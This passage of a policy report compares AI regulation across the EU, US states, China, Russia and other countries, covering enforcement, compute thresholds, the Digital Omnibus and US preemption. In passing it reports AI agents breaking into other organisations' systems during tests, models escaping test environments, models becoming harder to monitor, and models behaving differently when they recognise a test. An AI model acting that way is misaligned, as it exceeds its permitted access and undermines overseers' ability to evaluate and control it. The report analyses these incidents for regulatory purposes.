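The US Commerce Department, which is not one of these five authorities, took the strongest known action against a frontier model when it put two Anthropic models under export controls in June. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described this as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

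### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

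The Commission took several weeks to say publicly which companies had received its requests. The first requests, in late August, concerned safety and security, as well as copyright and transparency. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any, and Cornelißen cites a report that the requests had gone mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in an October interview that both companies had received requests, as had several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

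The safety questions covered three topics, as Virkkunen described them that month:

- how providers secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of;
- how outside experts evaluate the models;
- how providers monitor what people use the models for.

In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the companies may be unable to give the full number of incidents, because they can count only the ones they notice.

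Article 91 of the AI Act is the legal basis for formal requests. A company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined as much as one that breaks the safety duties.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing.

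The argument is strongest for a model that the company has never released, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market. Even then, the exemption may only delay the company's obligations. Once the company puts the model on the EU market, it must assess systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence of such a risk. That assessment would come after the damage to the other organisation had already happened.

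On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, but its spokesman would not say when the company filed it. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty.

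### What the Commission can do next

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission has further steps available:

1. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months.
2. Under Article 93, it can order corrections or take the model off the market, normally after a structured dialogue.
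3. Under Article 101, it can open proceedings for a fine. It must give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

The Commission does not have to finish one step before taking the next. It may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. For this it needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, plus an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

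This is a lower standard of proof than the "serious and substantiated concern" the Commission needs before it can require a developer to mitigate a risk. But the Commission still has to point to a breach. If the lawyers are right that the Act does not cover pre-release testing, an accident during such a test would not count as one, however urgent the danger. The Commission would have to find some other failure, such as weak cybersecurity around a model already on sale.

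By early December the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, an interim measure or a fine against either company.

### How the CAC punished ByteDance over labels

China's best-documented case concerned three services from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI had failed to label AI-generated content properly. According to Reuters' report of the CAC's statement, authorities had summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised those responsible. The CAC did not disclose the size of any fine or whom it had punished.

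ByteDance's Jianying is a video editor, and its Jimeng AI generates images and video. TechNode (2026) uses their names abroad, CapCut and Dreamina AI. The CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules that had taken effect the previous September. Its local offices handled the meetings with the companies, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026).

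The regulator had already used a harsher penalty than any it publicly imposed on ByteDance. In November 2025, it had some apps removed from app stores for breaking the labelling rules, which had taken effect less than three months earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. Removing ByteDance's video editor, one of the most popular in the country, would have hurt many users who had done nothing wrong.

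The CAC issued a further labelling policy in May and confirmed on 10 July that short-video platforms had taken action under it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures*. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September the CAC's wider campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts. The CAC said that the companies behind the main Chinese chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had stepped up their labelling and tightened their review of training data and answers.

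On 15 September the CAC published another set of cases, including labelling violations and a case about an intermediary that gave customers access to large models through an application programming interface, which lets one program use another. *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) says both deserve companies' attention. Intermediaries matter because a company without direct access to a model may be able to get access through one.

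The CAC has shown that it will punish even a very large developer and then check the rest of the industry. But labelling rules are easy to enforce, because an inspector can make a video in an app and see whether it carries a label. Finding out whether a model can escape a test environment would require a suitable test and probably direct access to the model. The CAC's campaign figures are therefore good evidence of its reach, but very little evidence that it can evaluate frontier models.

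### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The main training run uses 4 × 10²⁵ of these, and reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation use 0.5 × 10²⁵ each. The company has never trained a larger model, and it offers this one wherever it lawfully can.

| Rules | What counts | Result |
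|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | All 5 × 10²⁵ operations, against a threshold of 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk; strictest model duties apply |
| California: SB 53 | At least 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, against a threshold of 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model |
| New York: RAISE Act | Same as California, from January 2027 | Not a frontier model |
| China: Interim Measures | Whether the public in mainland China can use the service | Filing before launch, then content and labelling rules |
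| Russia: Law 243-FZ | Parameters, against a threshold of one billion | Large model; must tell users about rights to its output |

Under EU rules, the company would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, and meet the basic duties of every model provider as well as the extra duties for systemic risk. If it broke these duties, the fine could reach $30 million, or 3% of its revenue.

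The frontier laws in California and New York would require none of this. The company has twice the revenue needed to be a "large" frontier developer, but revenue counts only if it has also trained, or started training, a frontier model. SB 53 counts the main run and the reinforcement learning and does not mention synthetic data. The omission makes no difference here because even the full total is half the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would matter for a model that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for ordinary training and another 10²⁵ for synthetic data, which would pass the threshold only if the synthetic data counted. California's lawyers would have to argue over whether it did.

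If the company later added 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, it would exceed the threshold in both states. It would need a safety framework and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, or 0.1% of its revenue.

China's rules do not depend on compute. The company could not lawfully launch a public chatbot there without completing the CAC's filing process. If it served Chinese users from abroad without complying, the CAC could have the service blocked. The company would probably stay out of the Chinese market.

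Russia's threshold is set in parameters. If the main run used 20 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives about 330 billion parameters, hundreds of times that threshold. The company would have to tell Russian users about their rights to the model's output, and from March 2027 it would also need labelling tools if its website had enough Russian users. It could not obtain sovereign or national status because it is American-owned, so the security and documentation duties that come with that status would not apply.

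### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the thresholds

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not necessarily minor. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that level, which McCandlish also disclosed. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Researchers who relied on those estimates may therefore have thought that California's law covered models it did not.

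This is a serious problem for the American state laws, which don't require a developer to publish a release report or send incident reports for a model below their threshold. Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer, since "most" leaves room for at least one model above the threshold. But a competitor that kept every model just below it would have no obligations under these laws, even if it had the best model in the world.

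The EU is better placed, though Kaplan's statement doesn't show by how much. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could have used 9 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold, or 9 × 10²⁴, just below it. In the second case the automatic presumption would not apply, so the Commission would have to learn about the model and designate it based on its capabilities. The company might contest that decision.

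Lowering California's threshold to the EU's would mostly delay the point at which models with a given capability fall below it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, still just above the EU's threshold. In the third year it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ and drop below. At that rate, the lower threshold would keep such models covered for only about two more years.

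The disclosure changes nothing in China or Russia, whose rules make no real attempt to pick out the most dangerous models.

### The complaint that companies check themselves

Compute thresholds have a more practical weakness, which is that only the developer knows how much compute was used in total. This was one of the concerns behind the open letter that the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent to the European Council in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

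The signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, particularly about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

They are right about how the Act works day to day. The Commission needs a reason before it can investigate a provider's compute total or test results.

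Claims about compute are easier to check. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a company runs 20,000 of them for 73 days and uses 40% of their capacity, it performs about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials could compare a company's declaration with its chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. If this company declared only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, to stay below the EU's threshold, it would be claiming to have used about 6% of its chips' capacity, which would give officials a good reason to ask for the detailed records.

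The company could reply that the chips had spent most of that time answering customers or running unrelated experiments. Officials would then need to know what each job was for. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the same difficulty, proposing a way to classify AI companies' work so that governments or companies can limit the compute spent on making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A regulator counting training compute could likewise treat a job as training unless the company showed otherwise.

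Evaluation results are harder to verify. Someone has to rerun the tests on the same version of the model, with enough access to notice if the developer chose easy questions or the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. The Commission has the legal power to get that access but may lack the staff to use it.

Developers have started to give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company also proposes to publish how it divides its compute between different kinds of work. These offers are useful, but Anthropic could withdraw them, and they reveal nothing about developers that make no such offer.

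METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, gives an idea of what such access can achieve. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

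A regulator could see that evidence without redactions and keep it confidential, but it might still struggle to reach a firm conclusion. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed. Similarly, the AI Office might obtain every document it asked for about a model it suspected of being dangerous and still be unable to substantiate its concern well enough to order a safeguard.

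## Will each government keep its rules

A developer has little reason to build its safety work around a law it expects to disappear. Russia's law puts so few duties on frontier developers that repealing it would hardly affect them. Since November 2025, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act, President Trump has tried to stop American states from regulating AI, and China's cabinet has revived its plan for a comprehensive AI statute.

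### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. European standards bodies had already missed two deadlines for the standards that would help companies comply. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments (*Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*, 2026). The part that changes the AI Act became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

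The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that standards or similar help was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed starting dates, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes. Companies can now plan around them instead of waiting for an announcement, as the Commission's version would have required.

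The lawmakers had to publish the amendments by 2 August 2026, or the original date would have applied until they did. They reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, and formally adopted the text in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the number given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It took effect on 27 July.

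| Rule | Start before the Omnibus | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
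| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The two bans are new restrictions in a law that its sponsors presented as simplification. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a note from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes them. AKOS's other note, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, explains that the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach and mainly change deadlines and how supervisors divide their work.

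The Omnibus gave frontier developers almost no relief and, if anything, strengthened their regulator, the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the office among the changes. The office now also supervises many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, so it can oversee a chatbot and its model together.

### Relief or delay

The case for the Omnibus is that companies need time to comply after the standards appear. Under the old timetable, a company that sells hiring software would have had to comply two months before the first European standard appeared in October 2026. It now has about 14 months from that date. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note on the proposal, argued that the changes kept the Act's obligations and core safeguards and were meant only to ensure that companies could comply in practice.

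Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, sees the same facts as a failure. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained time. Raposo gives the delay for stand-alone systems as 17 months, but it is 16.

Both accounts are right about what happened, since the delay left most of the duties unchanged. It still saves money for companies that would otherwise have paid lawyers to guess what the standards would require. But if the remaining standards are late again, the Commission will face the same choice in 2027, and companies that expect another postponement may put off preparing.

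The Omnibus also shows how quickly the EU can change the Act. Its amendments are the first since the EU adopted the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They took just over eight months, while the original law took more than three years. A future Commission could try to amend the duties on frontier models just as quickly.

It would need approval from Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's people. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in 2023. Together they have almost half of the EU's population, but they would still need the support of 12 more governments.

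The Commission could weaken the frontier rules more easily by not enforcing them than by changing the text. No national regulator can enforce the model duties in its place, so a Commission worried about American trade retaliation could just never fine anyone.

### Washington against the states

Opponents of the American state laws have mostly sought federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had resisted it. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight* reports that Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later.

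On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to fail. That autumn, Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with federal policy (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The order threatened California most, since it had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

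The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. It had still not done so that spring, according to a Jenner & Block newsletter on the case. Without the list, nobody outside the government knew which laws it would target next.

### What the courts have done

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado over a 2024 law against discrimination by automated tools in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

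The department argued that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Before any judge ruled on that argument, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

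Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of real people, took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing. The judge also found no irreparable harm but did not assess whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. In Europe, by contrast, the Omnibus had just banned much the same use of AI across 27 countries.

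Neither case has much bearing on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. An argument about racial discrimination does not obviously apply to a rule that developers must report safety incidents. A challenger to California's SB 53 would more likely argue that the state cannot force companies to publish documents about their views on risk.

A 2024 federal appeals court ruling gives that argument some support. The court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment's free speech protections by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. California could answer that a safety framework is closer to a factual account of a company's own procedures. It could add that several leading developers published such frameworks before the state required them, though a company that publishes something voluntarily may still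 object to being ordered to do so.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise between critics of state AI laws and supporters of regulation. Their draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would have imposed federal duties on large developers to address catastrophic risk.

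The draft borrowed its disclosure rules from California and New York but went further than Illinois on audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that a federal centre would license the auditors, who would judge whether a company had kept its own promises and whether its safeguards were adequate. The draft gave nobody the power to make companies follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would include that power.

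Several safety groups opposed the trade. One told reporters that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Others feared that the wording would also override state laws protecting children. Supporters replied that the federal government needed to start building expertise at once and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would delay that work.

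Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It would set national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

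By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and some members of Congress wanted further rules. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

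In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human abilities and systems that show "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use.

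Reason reported that Casar has since called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which is hard to define. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, so a ban on AI that helps to build AI would prohibit work that laboratories do every day. A ban on only fully automated research would be easier to accept, but a company could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in charge.

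Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take control in January. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races undecided.

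How much AI affected the result is unclear. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a voter can care a great deal about AI and still back the party they would have backed anyway.

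The new majorities can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The table uses WilmerHale's seat counts and assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 256 | 0 |
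| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

Finding five Republican senators to support an AI bill looks realistic, since Republicans have helped write several. Far fewer are likely to defy Trump openly, and 12 would have to, so an ordinary AI bill probably needs his signature.

### What Trump might sign

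Trump's statements on AI regulation have been mixed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

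Trump's decisions may depend on who has his attention. He withdrew his June order on voluntary model testing at the last minute, then signed it the following week after his chief of staff, treasury secretary and national cyber director revived it. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the leading opponent of AI regulation in Trump's circle, had tried to stop the order.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He argues that Trump could sign it because defeat may turn him against his advisers and because AI companies, already thinking about a Democratic president in 2029, will soften their opposition. Hashim wrote this the morning after the election. Trump's speech to foreign leaders two weeks later is evidence against his prediction.

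A bill that requires national audits and incident reports, with some preemption of state AI laws, seems more likely than one that makes developers get approval before a release. Trump has wanted preemption since at least 2025 and could present such a law as a victory over the states. Democrats now have little reason to give him broad preemption, so a bill consisting mainly of that probably won't pass before 2029. Some Republicans dislike preemption too. Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said in June that he disagreed with Trump on it.

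Congress could also put AI rules into a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice because a veto would hold up military programmes. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021, the only override of his first term. Republicans have one last chance to use the same method for preemption before they lose their majorities. Congress must deal with government funding by 11 December and also has the defence bill on its year-end agenda, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). But Democrats can block most bills in the Senate and gain by waiting until January.

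Committee chairs can investigate and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects a shift from deregulation to oversight. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and the states. A committee could subpoena evidence that California's attorney general would otherwise have to sue to obtain, but it could not fine a company for breaking a safety promise.

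### China's unfinished AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, included a comprehensive AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative agendas, planning each time to send a draft to the national legislature. The draft was not on the 2025 agenda, and regulators continued to issue narrower rules, including those on labelling and AI companions.

Scholars had meanwhile written their own drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a model law in August 2023 and later revised it. Under it, companies would need a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky products and could register most other products more simply. A new national AI office would run the system.

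A rival draft, published in March 2024 by legal scholars including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, relied less on permits. It would put special duties on "critical" AI, which includes foundation models above a certain size or level of use. This is closer to the EU's approach to frontier models than anything China has enacted. Neither draft has official status, but both contain provisions that legislators could borrow.

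The State Council returned to the subject in May 2026 with an agenda that called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The agenda gave no date for a draft, but its wording on other laws was firmer. The State Council would submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature and was preparing to submit a law on cybercrime.

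Two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, told the newspaper Legal Daily in July that China regulates particular sectors first and will move to a national law once conditions allow. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpts the interview. The scholars' priorities for the next three to five years included moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments from administrative measures into higher-level law "when appropriate". They also wanted legislators to remove barriers to AI development.

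A comprehensive law in 2027 therefore looks unlikely. Even after the State Council submits a draft, the legislature's standing committee usually considers a bill three times, often months apart.

The delay matters less than it would in Europe or America, because the CAC's filing system does not depend on the missing law. No opposition party can campaign to repeal the system, and a company would be unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to strike it down.

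But the CAC can relax administrative measures much faster than a legislature can change a statute. A comprehensive law would make relaxing the rules slower and more visible. It could also make them milder from the start if its drafters prioritized removing barriers for industry.

### Which rules are most exposed

How easily a government could repeal a rule is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether it will. The CAC could drop its filing requirement more easily than Brussels or Washington could change a statute, but it has the least reason to, because filing gives the Party control over what chatbots tell the public. The rules most at risk are those that a powerful opponent wants to remove and has some means of removing.

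The American state laws fit that description best. The president opposes state regulation, the Justice Department has assigned lawyers to challenge it, and one act of Congress could override all three frontier laws. A Supreme Court ruling against compelled safety disclosures could do similar damage, which the states could not reverse by passing another law.

The United States could still lead without the state laws. If Congress replaced them with national audits and incident reports, California would lose its role, but frontier developers would face stricter rules from a government with more power over them. A federal law that overrode the state laws and put little in their place would damage American leadership. The midterms have made such a law unlikely for two years, though the 2028 elections could make it possible again.

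The AI Act's duties on frontier models are harder to repeal, since that would take a proposal from the Commission and the consent of Parliament and most member governments. Their weakness is enforcement, which depends on the Commission alone. If the Commission has still not evaluated a model or opened a case by August 2027, when the last grace period for older models ends, developers may reasonably start to treat the duties as optional.

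## Do other countries copy these laws or resist them

If other countries copy a rule, it can survive abroad even if the government that wrote it weakens it or stops enforcing it. Few countries have copied any of the four jurisdictions' laws in full. A Comparitech survey of 178 countries, as summarised by Tech Jacks Solutions, found comprehensive AI laws in 33. Of these, 27 are EU members that share one statute, which leaves six countries outside the EU.

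Lawmakers more often borrow particular provisions, as they have in the laws of South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan and in a bill in Brazil.

### South Korea's partial copy

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024. The act took effect in January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and water supply. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats this category as equivalent to the EU's high-risk one. Foreign providers must also appoint a local representative (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), which resembles an EU requirement.

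Korean legislators left out much of what makes the EU's AI Act costly. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that the Korean law has no compulsory outside audit, no EU-style bans and a maximum fine of 30 million won, about €21,000. In the EU, a company with €1 billion in turnover could be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice, more than 3,000 times as much.

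South Korea's government decided to spend the first year of its AI Basic Act on guidance rather than punishment. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division called this a reference case for regulators elsewhere. Amazon has to comply with such laws, so its praise is better evidence that companies like the approach than that it works.

South Korea's implementing decree sets the compute threshold for safety duties on the most powerful models at 10²⁶ operations, as California does, rather than the EU's 10²⁵. Developers of models above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents. The higher threshold suits Korean developers, which have far less money for training than the leading American ones.

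Borrowing a category from another country's law without the related definitions can leave gaps. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won about banks that build their own AI to screen loan applications. Such a bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside South Korea's AI Basic Act. It might then not tell applicants that an AI had assessed them. The EU's Act avoids this problem by also covering "deployers", organisations that use an AI system in their own work.

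South Korea may yet move closer to the EU. Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads the Korean association for AI law, thinks officials may consult the EU's detailed criteria when they revise the rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI, 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. However, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) describes amendments from July 2026 that mostly promote AI, for example by having public bodies consider AI products first. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

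### Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but the act sets no fines, so it hardly binds developers.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It resembles the AI Act in sorting systems by risk (high, medium or low), requiring checks on high-risk systems and making companies label some AI-generated content. Companies have at least a year to bring older systems into line. The law also sets up a national AI fund, which is closer to China's industrial policy than to anything in the AI Act.

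Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, is in some ways closer to the EU's than South Korea's is. It restricts social scoring, manipulative techniques and emotion recognition, and requires labels on synthetic content. Authors can object to developers training models on their work, much as they can in the EU. Kazakhstan belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union with Russia, yet its legislators adopted European-style restrictions months before Russia's government removed similar duties from its own bill. This is early evidence against the idea that Russia's neighbours will follow its lead.

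### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved a comprehensive AI bill on 10 December 2024. Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, scheduled a vote for 27 May 2026, but it did not happen, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June, Motta said the committee's report was unfinished and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) then reported a delay until after the October elections.

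Brazil's AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it by October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that it was still in the Chamber on 5 November. If the Chamber changes it significantly, the Senate must vote again. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* had predicted that missing an August deadline would probably push the bill into 2027.

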